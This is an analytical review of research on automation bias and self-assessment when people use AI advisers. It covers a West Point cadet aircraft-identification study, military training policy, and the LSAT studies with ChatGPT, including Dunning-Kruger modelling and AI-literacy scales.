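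The model of automation bias raises a similar problem, because the cadets' advantage remains when they are compared with civilians who have the same AI background. The standard errors for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score and age are similar, which suggests that the researchers standardized these four measures, so each coefficient shows the effect of one standard deviation. The cadets' average AI background was about one standard deviation above the public's, so its coefficient would have to be about −0.9 to explain their advantage. It was 0.069, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.30.

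This rules out an explanation in which errors fall steadily as AI background increases. The relationship could still be curved despite the flat line, but to account for the cadets' results, errors would have to drop steeply between index values of 0.25 and 0.41, where the original equation predicts hardly any change in switching.

The cadet study neither confirms nor refutes the curve. Lower switching in a group near the predicted peak is evidence against AI background being the main influence on reliance, but the two groups differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to establish a curve. A better test would be to fit a curve within the full nine-country sample, using errors in the easier rounds instead of switching. The original survey recorded all the data needed for this test.

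### Other reasons the cadets might do better

The cadets were much better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52%, barely above chance. People who can identify an aircraft by its wings and tail need advice less and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. This would also explain why cadets resisted human and AI advice equally.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found no significant effect, but most of the differences between individual civilians' scores were probably luck, as in the full nine-country sample. With that much luck in the scores, their coefficient understates the effect of real skill. The rest of the cadets' advantage in skill then appears in the model as an effect of being at West Point.

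Differences in effort could also explain these results, since careless participants would score close to chance during practice and sometimes match wrong advice by accident. The cadets' course director asked them to take the survey, and they may have taken it more seriously than members of an online panel, even though their tiny bonus depended only on finishing, not on accuracy.

Selection could also explain why the cadets differed from the public. West Point chooses its students, and fewer than half of the cadets who received the email completed the survey. The comparison group had attended many kinds of university in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues matched the groups on age and university attendance and adjusted for sex, but not for country. Comparing cadets with American students at similarly selective universities would remove some of these differences.

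Military training may help even without involving AI. All cadets go through basic training and take courses on warfighting and decisions with serious consequences. They may have learned to trust a careful first observation, or not to change a decision without good reason. Kahn and colleagues consider this training part of the explanation but acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference.

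French research suggests that military experience can matter separately from knowledge of AI. To test whether older and more experienced people favour automation more, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d’automatisation*, gave 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots from the military a simulated mission to attack ground targets. The pilots had to choose between information from a human and information from an AI, each with a stated reliability between 20% and 90%. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots did so more strongly.

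That experiment also weakens Kahn and colleagues' claim to have the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the French pilots chose between two advisers, while the cadets chose between an adviser and their own judgment. A preference for human advice does not show that a pilot would notice an AI's mistake.

The three-year gap between the surveys further complicates the comparison. The civilians answered before ChatGPT came out, whereas the cadets had been exposed to chatbots for two and a half years and had probably seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to this exposure. They still consider the old public sample a fair comparison, partly because the aircraft task has not changed. A new survey of young civilians could resolve the question. If their errors had fallen to the cadets' level since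 2022, West Point's training would explain little of the difference between the original groups.

### From the cadets to training policy

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the study's results as reassuring news for a Pentagon that was encouraging wider use of AI, and suggested that similar training might benefit the American public. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias "could be effective", but added that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

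Defense One's headline goes beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not train anyone or test cadets before and after a course. The article also describes the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, but the adviser in the experiment only identified aircraft as friendly or enemy. It reports that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, whereas participants read in the survey how much the adviser had been tested.

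Governments had already assumed that training could help reduce automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which about 60 countries have endorsed, calls for personnel to understand the capabilities and limits of AI systems, partly for this reason. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces may be unusually well placed to reduce this bias because they can test systems, write rules for their use and train operators rigorously, whereas a company has much less control over its customers.

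Such training can mean teaching people to rely on a machine, as in Kahn's example of a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. The Navy has already determined how far to trust the computer, so pilots do not have to. This argument for training depends on good testing and clear procedures, and it would still hold if general knowledge of AI had no effect on reliance.

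Marchand and colleagues cite earlier work in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine's recommendations. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues conclude from accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft that interface design can contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. They recommend combining training with better design and procedures.

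In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) extends the claim about knowledge to nuclear strategy and asks whether AI will make nuclear war more likely. One danger is a false alarm from an early-warning system. In 1983, a Soviet system reported an attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Automation bias could lead a future officer to believe such a report.

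Horowitz proposes that attitudes to a new technology pass through three periods. At first, people expect more of it than it can deliver, which encourages automation bias. Accidents and disappointment then lead to a "trust gap", in which people underrate the technology even as it improves. Finally, as people gain knowledge and experience, their expectations come to match reality. He cites the nine-country experiment as evidence that knowledge can reduce automation bias even in the first period, and recommends educating early-warning operators, commanders and policymakers about what algorithms can and cannot do.

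The experiment supports this less well than it may seem to. Horowitz's periods describe how a society's expectations of a technology change over the years, from too much trust to too little and then to good judgment. The theory behind the nine-country curve compares people with different backgrounds at one time, and its sequence runs from too little trust to too much and then to good judgment. Evidence for one sequence is therefore not evidence for the other.

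If the curve did show what happens as people learn, it would also complicate the policy advice. A short introduction to AI would make most of the nine-country sample follow AI advice more often, because at least three quarters of them were still on the curve's rising side. Only teaching that took people well past the peak would reduce their reliance. A little distrust may be safer in a warning centre. Horowitz suggests that slightly underrating a good algorithm could be a useful hedge against automation bias when the task is to detect a missile attack.

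## Law-school logic questions with ChatGPT

The aircraft experiments recorded whether people followed individual pieces of advice, whereas Fernandes and colleagues asked people how well they had done on a whole test taken with an AI. Their paper, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume. The detailed figures here come from the January 2025 version of the preprint. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the journal version, gives the same sample sizes and matching rounded scores.

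### Twenty problems and a chat window

For Study 1, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed the answers of 246. Participants solved 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which Jansen and colleagues had also given to people working alone. One problem presents a short argument that a lie detector is worthless against someone who knows they are lying. Participants had to choose what the argument's author implies about the device, with options including that it is useless, sometimes worthless or often inaccurate.

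Each problem appeared on the left of the screen, next to a ChatGPT window running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem and could send as many as they liked. A button copied the problem and its answer options for pasting into the chat. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had got right.

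Participants using ChatGPT answered an average of 12.98 questions correctly but estimated 16.50, about 3.5 too many. Jansen and colleagues' 3,543 participants had averaged 9.45 without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people using it.

The preprint counts 136 of the 246 participants (55%) as having beaten ChatGPT, and treats this as a sign that they and the AI achieved something together that the AI could not do alone. But to be counted, a participant only had to score 14 or more, just above ChatGPT's average. A single run of ChatGPT would also beat that average about half the time, so participants who copied every answer would produce much the same percentage.

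When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 22% said they used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% described it as a partner, with phrases such as "we did this". Aalto University says that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Participants sent 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempted problems, an average of 2.4 per problem, but about three quarters of those prompts were copies or near-copies of the question. That average is consistent with Aalto's statement if people often pasted a question in several pieces.

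These approaches seem to have made little difference to scores. The preprint lists an average of only 10.5 for those who used ChatGPT as a check, but two rows of the table were probably swapped. The group averages fit the overall average much better if that figure belongs to the 17 people whose descriptions were unclear. The 31 people who saw the AI as a partner averaged 13.1, the same as the heavy copiers, but estimated their own scores at 18.2, compared with the copiers' 16.8.

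Participants also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average estimate was 17.7, about four points too high. A few people must have typed numbers above 20, because the estimates vary more than a 20-point scale allows. But the groups with a plausible spread gave similar averages of 17.7 and 18.0. So people overrated the AI by about as much as they overrated their own results with it. Someone who copies a wrong answer and thinks it is right has misjudged ChatGPT, without necessarily overrating their own reasoning.

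They also overrated themselves. On average they thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, two more than Jansen and colleagues' participants solved. This kind of error matters most to people who will later have to work alone. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a paper on learning with AI assistants (2026), cites earlier research in which learners who practised with support overestimated how much they understood when tested without it.

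### What the control group reveals

Study 1 could not show whether ChatGPT caused the overestimation, because every participant used ChatGPT. Study 2 added a group that solved the same problems without AI. It also offered everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their score, in case people in Study 1 had overestimated because they had no reason to estimate carefully.

| Study 2 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
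|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence when right (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and estimated their own scores 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported figures, runs from about 0.9 points less overestimation with ChatGPT to 0.7 points more. A small effect in either direction remains possible, but the study found no evidence that ChatGPT increased overestimation.

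Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation was slightly larger without AI, but summaries often omit this. Koch's diagram of the findings, for example, shows the gap between performance and self-assessment widening when people use AI. That fits the comparison with Jansen and colleagues' older sample better than the comparison with the control group in Study 2.

The same results look worse for AI when measured by the share of mistakes people expected. People with ChatGPT got 6.7 problems wrong on average but expected only 2.9 mistakes, or 43% of the actual number. People without it got 10.3 wrong and expected 6.4, or 62%. For someone deciding how carefully to check finished work, this share may matter more than the difference between expected and actual mistakes. But confidence exceeded accuracy by less in the AI group. Average confidence was about 85 with ChatGPT, when 67% of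 answers were right, and about 75 without it, when 49% were right. This comparison is rough because participants were not asked to rate their confidence as a percentage chance.

The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush through logic problems tend to score badly. If they still gave ordinary estimates of their scores, including them would have increased overestimation in the group without AI, so this imbalance probably doesn't hide a harmful effect of ChatGPT.

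The bonus did not lower estimates, since people using ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.5 points in Study 1 and 3.8 in Study 2. But the bonus was only 50 pence, a weak incentive for a task that took the AI group about 52 minutes and paid £7 an hour. A stronger test would offer a larger bonus and compare participants with and without it in the same study.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

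The researchers measured metacognitive sensitivity by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Study 2, the average was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, so in both groups a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one only about six times in ten. About four in five people in each group scored above 0.5, so their ratings carried some information, but not much. With ChatGPT, average confidence was only about three points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

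Fernandes and colleagues connect this low sensitivity with copying and pasting. That explanation is plausible for the AI group, since someone who hasn't worked through a problem has few clues about whether the answer is right. Yet people who worked through every problem themselves were no better at judging whether their answers were right. LSAT writers design wrong options to attract people, which may make mistakes hard to notice with or without AI.

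ChatGPT may still have affected confidence in a less visible way. Koch describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, with 301 participants, in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. In Study 2, the AI group was also more confident, by nine or ten points, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the AI group also had good reason to be more confident, because more of its answers were right.

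### A model of skill, bias and noise

The researchers' most striking claim is that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect disappear. It rests on a statistical model that describes both scores and self-estimates with three quantities. Each person has a level of *skill*, while everyone in the same group shares one level of *bias* and one of *noise*:

chance of answering a question correctly = Φ(skill)

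chance the person believes they have = Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, such as 0 into 50%, 1 into about 84% and −1 into about 16%. The model then treats a score as the number of successes in 20 tries, each with the first probability of success, and a self-estimate as the number in 20 tries with the second. The model is Bayesian, so the researchers start with broad assumptions about the unknown quantities and use the data to narrow each one to a range of likely values.

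A positive bias raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 shrinks the number inside the brackets towards zero, which moves estimates towards 10 out of 20. The estimates of strong and weak performers are then closer together than their scores. If noise equals 1, an estimate depends only on skill and the shared bias.

Someone with a skill of 0 should get 10 right. With the ChatGPT group's values from Study 2 (a bias of 0.63 and noise of 1.13), the second formula gives Φ(0.56), or 71%, so the model predicts that this person will estimate about 14.

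The table gives the model's central estimates, then the self-estimates they imply for people whose skill should earn them 5, 10 or 15 points.

| Group | Bias | Noise (95% interval) | Estimate at 5 | Estimate at 10 | Estimate at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no AI (Jansen and colleagues' sample) | 0.23 | 1.78 (1.69–1.88) | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.9 |
| Study 1, ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 (0.84–1.19) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
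| Study 2, no AI | 0.75 | 1.53 (1.18–1.96) | 10.4 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Study 2, ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 (0.93–1.36) | 9.7 | 14.2 | 17.5 |

Fernandes and colleagues say that a Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive bias and noise above 1. By this definition, both groups without AI showed the effect, while noise in both ChatGPT groups was too close to 1 to distinguish from it. In Study 2, the model gives a probability of about 97.5% that noise was lower with ChatGPT than without it. This is fairly good evidence that the groups differed, but weaker evidence that noise disappeared with ChatGPT, because values as high as 1.36 remain plausible for that group.

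In Study 1, bias was about twice as high with ChatGPT as in Jansen and colleagues' sample, which worked without AI. In Study 2, which recruited a control group at the same time, bias was slightly lower with ChatGPT. The preprint attributes the discrepancy to less precise estimates from Study 2's smaller sample. But the two samples without AI had biases of 0.23 and 0.75, with intervals of 0.21 to 0.25 and 0.58 to 0.95. Imprecision can't explain a gap that large, so the two groups must have judged themselves differently for some other reason. This makes the older sample a poor baseline for measuring AI's effect.

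### Does AI remove the Dunning-Kruger effect?

The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern persisted. In both studies, ChatGPT users in the lowest-scoring quartile overestimated themselves significantly more than those in the highest-scoring quartile. Dolan writes that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, but the quartile comparisons contradict this. Even the statistical model for Study 2 predicts that ChatGPT users overestimate by 4.7 points at a score of 5 and by 2.5 at a score of 15. This difference is partly because people near the top of the scale have little room to guess too high.

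The difference between the lowest and highest groups was smaller with AI. In Study 2, the standardised difference was 0.73 with ChatGPT and 1.42 without it. This is probably due to range restriction, which means that one measure varies too little for its relationship with another to show. When most people submit answers from the same chatbot, their scores are similar.

Scores in Study 1 were so similar that many people tied, which made the groups uneven. The "bottom quarter" contained 110 of the 246 participants, everyone who scored 13 or less, and the "top quarter" contained only 22. The reported averages imply that the top group started at 16 and that hardly anyone scored higher than that, so the remaining 114 people must have scored 14 or 15.

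Based on calculations from the reported tests, the bottom group in Study 1 averaged about 11 and overestimated by roughly 4.5 points, while the top group averaged about 16 and overestimated by a little under two. Without AI, the bottom and top quarters would average around 5 and 14. If overestimation fell by 0.7 points for every extra correct answer, the gap in overestimation between the top and bottom quarters would be 6.3 points without AI and 3.5 with it, even though the relationship between scores and self-estimates was the same. The actual gap in Study 1 was nearly three points, so most of the apparent levelling could come from the narrower range of scores.

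Comparing slopes reduces this problem, because a slope describes the change per correct answer. Based on the correlations and spreads reported for Study 2, each extra correct answer went with 0.71 points less overestimation in the group without AI and 0.56 points less in the ChatGPT group. The difference between the slopes is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

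Unlike these simple slopes, the statistical model allows for luck on the test and for the limits of the scale. But it treats a person's 20 answers as independent tries with the same chance of success, which poorly describes people who copy from one chatbot. If GPT-4o had a 68% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, about 35% of people who copied everything would score 14 or 15 and 19% would score 16 or more. In Study 1, the figures were 46% and 9%. ChatGPT probably solved some problems nearly every time and failed on others nearly every time. If so, the statistical model overstates the role of luck in the AI group's scores, and its intervals for noise are less trustworthy.

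A more basic limitation is that the model gives each group a single value for noise. To test the dual-burden explanation, a model would have to let noise vary with skill. In this model, noise above 1 can arise even when everyone has equal insight. The studies therefore cannot show that AI removed a special deficit among low scorers, because the model does not test whether low scorers had one without AI.

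In discussing their study's limitations, Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware, rather than correcting anyone's lack of insight. This more cautious reading fits the scores. If most people hand in ChatGPT's answers, their scores reflect little of their own reasoning, so there are no longer clearly skilled and unskilled groups to compare.

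The pattern also returned in *The Illusion of Knowing* (Chuan, Li and Sun, 2026), which asked 506 people to assess the accuracy of health information written by AI. Low performers overestimated their ability and high performers underestimated theirs. Like most findings of this kind, this could reflect regression to the mean, but it suggests that any levelling in the ChatGPT studies came from sharing the AI's answers rather than merely from dealing with AI.

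### When the AI is nearly always right

GPT-4o is an old model, and its mistakes are essential to the result. It solved 68% of the problems, while its users believed they had solved about 85%. Suppose people copy every answer and keep estimating 17 out of 20, whatever model they use:

| AI's accuracy | Score from copying | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 17 | +7.0 |
| 68% (GPT-4o) | 13.7 | 17 | +3.3 |
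| 85% | 17.0 | 17 | 0 |
| 98% | 19.6 | 17 | −2.6 |

The last row is realistic for later models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave an official LSAT from April 2025 to eight reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of the test's 50 logical-reasoning questions and 99% of 633 others from older tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model, correctly answered all 77 questions on the April 2025 test, including reading comprehension. That test came out after each model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised it. Ku did not use the 20 problems from the ChatGPT studies, but those problems are of the same general kind as the LSAT questions.

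With such a model, the same people with the same habits would appear to underestimate themselves, though they would have no more insight than before. Someone who always guessed that their total was 20 would be almost perfectly accurate without reading any questions. Metacognitive sensitivity would also be hard to measure, because most people would have at most one wrong answer to compare with the right ones.

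Users who overrule the AI would score lower. If a user rejected two of the model's answers and got both problems wrong, their expected score would fall from 19.6 to about 17.6, close to an estimate of 17. When the AI is nearly perfect, needlessly overruling it is the main source of error, so a group of confident users who often preferred their own answers could still overestimate their performance.

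The calculation's least certain assumption is that estimates would stay near 17. They might well rise, since people hear that newer models are better and may have seen this themselves. Participants in Study 1 already expected ChatGPT alone to get nearly 18. If people using a model with 98% accuracy estimated 19 or 20, their error would be close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that people's confidence can stay the same while an AI's accuracy changes. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos, some of them with an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced one group's assistant with a deceptive one. That group's accuracy fell to about 20% on questions they answered without watching the relevant part of the video. When they had watched it, their accuracy was only five to nine percentage points lower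 than that of the group without AI. Confidence was almost the same with or without AI help.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe a more extreme case, in which AI clearly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and let people decline to answer. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence nearly doubled.

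That result is compatible with the control group in Study 2, because GPT-4o helped people enough to justify most of their extra confidence, whereas advice chosen to be wrong justified none of it. Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of its accuracy, so their figures show what can happen on the questions an otherwise reliable AI gets wrong, rather than what happens in ordinary use. When they rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately, but still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

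### Other tasks and later experiments

A good replication would use a newer model and a different task, and include people working without AI. For the task, Koch suggests coding, writing, clinical reasoning or workplace decisions. In tasks like these, people often choose when to consult an AI, whereas participants in the ChatGPT studies had to prompt it for every problem. Having that choice could make self-assessment more accurate if people turn to the AI when they know they are stuck, or less accurate if they stop asking once they feel sure.

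In the closest follow-up, *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, Welsch (2026), one of the original researchers, had 917 people solve 12 planning and organising problems with an AI assistant. One group used an ordinary assistant, and the others used versions designed to make people think harder about the quality of the results. Two of these versions reduced both overconfidence and errors in self-estimates. One showed a card about the assistant's reliability on each task, and the other presented contrasting replies.

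The experiment extends the earlier work to a new kind of problem and shows that the interface affects how well people judge their own results. But every group had an AI assistant, so the experiment cannot show whether AI made people more overconfident than they would have been without it. The two changes also had no demonstrable effect on how many problems people solved.

Across all the problems taken together, they improved sensitivity, meaning that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the ordinary assistant. Welsch did not establish a similar gain within individual problems, so people may have learned which problems were risky for the AI without becoming better at recognising whether the answer in front of them was right.

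## Does AI literacy predict overestimation?

People in the ChatGPT experiments overestimated their scores by three to four points on average, but individuals varied widely. Fernandes and colleagues looked for traits associated with larger errors and found that people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, which the researchers call unexpected.

### What SNAIL asks

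In *Development of the "Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy"*, Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023) designed SNAIL for people with no formal education in AI or computer science. They gave an existing list of statements to a varied group of such people and dropped eight that overlapped or fitted poorly. They then sorted the other 31 into three subscales using factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. People rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

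| Subscale | Statements | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 14 | "I can explain the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning" |
| Critical appraisal | 10 | "I can identify ethical issues surrounding artificial intelligence" |
| Practical application | 7 | "I can tell if the technologies I use are supported by artificial intelligence" |

Mount Sinai's online guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Learning and Discovery* lists all 31 statements but swaps the headings of the last two subscales.

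One of Horowitz and Kahn's quiz questions was on the same topic as the first sample statement, but on SNAIL people only have to claim they could explain the difference.

The ratings do carry some information. *Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* (Laupichler, Aster and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 377 students at two German medical schools and found higher ratings among those with more AI education. *Evaluating AI Courses* (Laupichler, Aster and colleagues, 2023) asked 25 students who had taken a course on neural networks to rate their AI literacy both now and before the course, and they reported gains on all three subscales. The researchers collected the earlier ratings in retrospect because learners often overrate themselves before a course, when they don't yet know how much there is to learn. By that reasoning, a high SNAIL score can come from knowing a lot or from knowing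 too little to notice the gaps.

### What went with higher ratings

The table gives the correlations for people who used ChatGPT. Sensitivity is again the area under the curve. With about 245 people in each study, a correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is above about 0.13 or below about −0.13.

| Correlation with | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
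|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: overestimation | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Study 1: estimated score | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Study 1: actual score | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Study 1: sensitivity | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Study 2: overestimation | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Study 2: estimated score | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Study 2: actual score | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Study 2: sensitivity | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

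Only technical understanding was significantly linked to overestimation in both studies. People who rated their own technical understanding highly expected better scores but did not get them. In Study 1, the average rating was 3.75 in the lowest-scoring group and 3.94 in the highest, so the rating is almost no use for judging how well someone did.

The result for sensitivity is less settled. In Study 2, people who rated their technical understanding higher were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the correlation in Study 1 was only half as strong and not significant. Chance could explain the difference between the two correlations. Any effect would be small. In Study 2, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated understanding was associated with a drop in sensitivity of about 0.025, from 0.62 to just under 0.60.

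The link is only partly due to confident people putting every answer near the top of the slider, which leaves little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Holding average confidence constant weakens the correlation in Study 2 from −0.21 to about −0.17.

### How large is the link?

Self-rated technical understanding and overestimation have a correlation of 0.21. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in overestimation that a linear relationship with self-rated technical understanding accounts for, which is about 4% (0.044).

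To turn the correlation into test questions, one needs the standard deviation of overestimation. In Study 1, the standard deviation was 3.72 for estimates and 2.88 for scores, and the correlation between them was 0.32. Since overestimation is the estimate minus the score:

standard deviation of overestimation = √(3.72² + 2.88² − 2 × 0.32 × 3.72 × 2.88) ≈ 3.9

expected difference = 0.21 × 3.9 ≈ 0.8 questions

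A person with a technical rating one standard deviation higher than another's would therefore be expected to overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a question more, out of 20. Their estimate would be about 0.6 of a question higher and their actual score about 0.2 lower. The same calculation for Study 2 gives a difference in overestimation of about 0.65 of a question.

In Study 1, technical ratings averaged 3.8 on the seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.6. On average, someone one standard deviation below the mean (2.2) would overestimate by 2.7 questions, and someone one standard deviation above it (5.4) would overestimate by 4.3. The overestimation that people at every level share is therefore larger than the difference between these two ratings. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of participants, the one with the higher technical rating would also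 overestimate more about 57% of the time.

The participants in these studies were members of the public, who answered a questionnaire meant for non-experts. Those who thought they understood the technology showed a weak tendency toward overconfidence. The studies did not identify any experts, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI experts are the most overconfident users.

Aalto University's description of the link as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect is also misleading. That effect concerns skill at the task itself, so in a reversal, people who were better at the logic problems would overestimate more. They overestimated less, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.42 between score and overestimation in the two ChatGPT groups. Fernandes and colleagues warn that people with limited knowledge of AI may overrate their expertise. If many of the high technical ratings came from such people,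 the result would look more like the ordinary Dunning-Kruger effect than its reverse.

### Generous self-raters and other explanations

Both measures in the correlation are self-assessments. Some people may rate themselves generously on everything they are asked about, and they would report both a high understanding of AI and a high test score. This tendency would not have to be strong. If it correlated at 0.4 with each measure, it would produce a correlation of 0.16 between them, close to the 0.17 and 0.18 that the studies found between technical ratings and estimated scores.

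SNAIL does little to prevent this. Deveci Topal, Toker Gökçe and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale*, a Turkish adaptation, that SNAIL has no reverse-scored statements, so agreeing with everything produces a high score. Gender could also contribute. Women in the medical-student survey rated their AI literacy lower than men did. If women also give lower estimates of their test scores, mixing the two groups would create some correlation even if there was none among women or among men.

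The three subscales give a partial test of this explanation. If only generosity mattered, each subscale should predict overestimation about equally well. In Study 2, the subscales did predict estimated scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.19. But people with high ratings for critical appraisal or practical application also scored slightly better, which offset some of their higher estimates, while those with high technical ratings scored slightly worse.

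None of these correlations with actual scores is significant by itself. But in both studies, technical understanding predicted overestimation better than practical application did (z = 2.7 and 2.5, from a standard test for comparing correlations within one group, applied to the published figures). The difference in how well technical understanding and critical appraisal predicted overestimation could be due to chance.

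So people rating themselves equally generously on every statement cannot explain the whole pattern. They might still be more generous on the technical statements. Most people can name an everyday use of AI, but far fewer can explain reinforcement learning, so a high self-rating there is more likely to be a bluff. The medical-student survey included one statement to catch implausible answers, which claimed that the respondent was among the world's top ten AI researchers, and seven people at least partly agreed with it. Several questions about invented AI techniques would measure this kind of bluffing more fully.

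Enthusiasm for AI could also explain the link. SNAIL scores correlated strongly with positive attitudes to AI among the medical students. People who like AI may assume that ChatGPT's answers are right and so raise their estimates of their own performance. In that case, the link would be specific to AI, but its cause would be trust in AI rather than knowledge of it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that familiarity with AI strengthens people's general tendency to see themselves as better than average.

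The order of the questions also matters, because participants filled in SNAIL after they had solved the problems and estimated their scores. Those who believed they had done very well with ChatGPT might then have felt that they understood AI well, so the overestimate could have raised the literacy rating rather than the other way round.

Study 2 could have tested whether the link depends on using AI, but the researchers did not give SNAIL to the group that worked alone. If self-rated understanding of neural networks also predicted overestimation among people solving logic problems without help, the explanation would have to be more general than the use of ChatGPT. Even with those data, the study would have been rather small for this comparison. If the true correlation was 0.20 with AI and zero without it, groups of 245 and 207 would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of showing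 a significant difference.

Chance is a weaker explanation. Fernandes and colleagues correlated three subscales with six other measures in each study, and about one of these 18 tests would be significant at the 5% level if there were no real correlations. But the correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 have p-values of roughly 0.001 and 0.002, so they remain significant after a strict correction for 18 tests, and the second study repeated the first. The correlation of 0.14 for critical appraisal in Study 2 would not remain significant even after a correction for three tests.

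### Self-rated against scored knowledge

SNAIL is a self-report, which would matter less if people's ratings closely matched what they knew. Researchers have recently started to check whether they do by giving the same people a questionnaire and a test with right and wrong answers.

Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, combined three such comparisons:

| People tested | Correlation between self-rated and scored AI literacy |
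|---|---|
| 120 | 0.21 |
| 514 | 0.04 |
| 2,131 | 0.05 |

The pooled correlation between AI literacy and overestimation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, which was not SNAIL. The largest study reported a p-value that does not match its correlation and sample size. Without that study, the pooled correlation rises to 0.11, but with only two studies the confidence interval is too wide to be useful.

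In each of the two larger studies, the scored test correlated at nearly 0.6 with another scored test, so the weak link does not mean that these tests measure nothing. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced one of the tests, notes that the gap between what people know and what they think they know also appears in research on other subjects.

A study from outside that programme found a somewhat closer match between self-ratings and test scores. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a scored test based on the same framework. One test question asked which classroom task would suit a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its output more varied; the answer was brainstorming. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged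 from 0.07 to 0.24. Correcting for measurement error in both would raise the highest of these to only about 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into groups with similar profiles. Among the 186 who had previously learned about AI literacy, 75 fell into a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 who had not, although 30 of them formed a group with low self-ratings and low scores.

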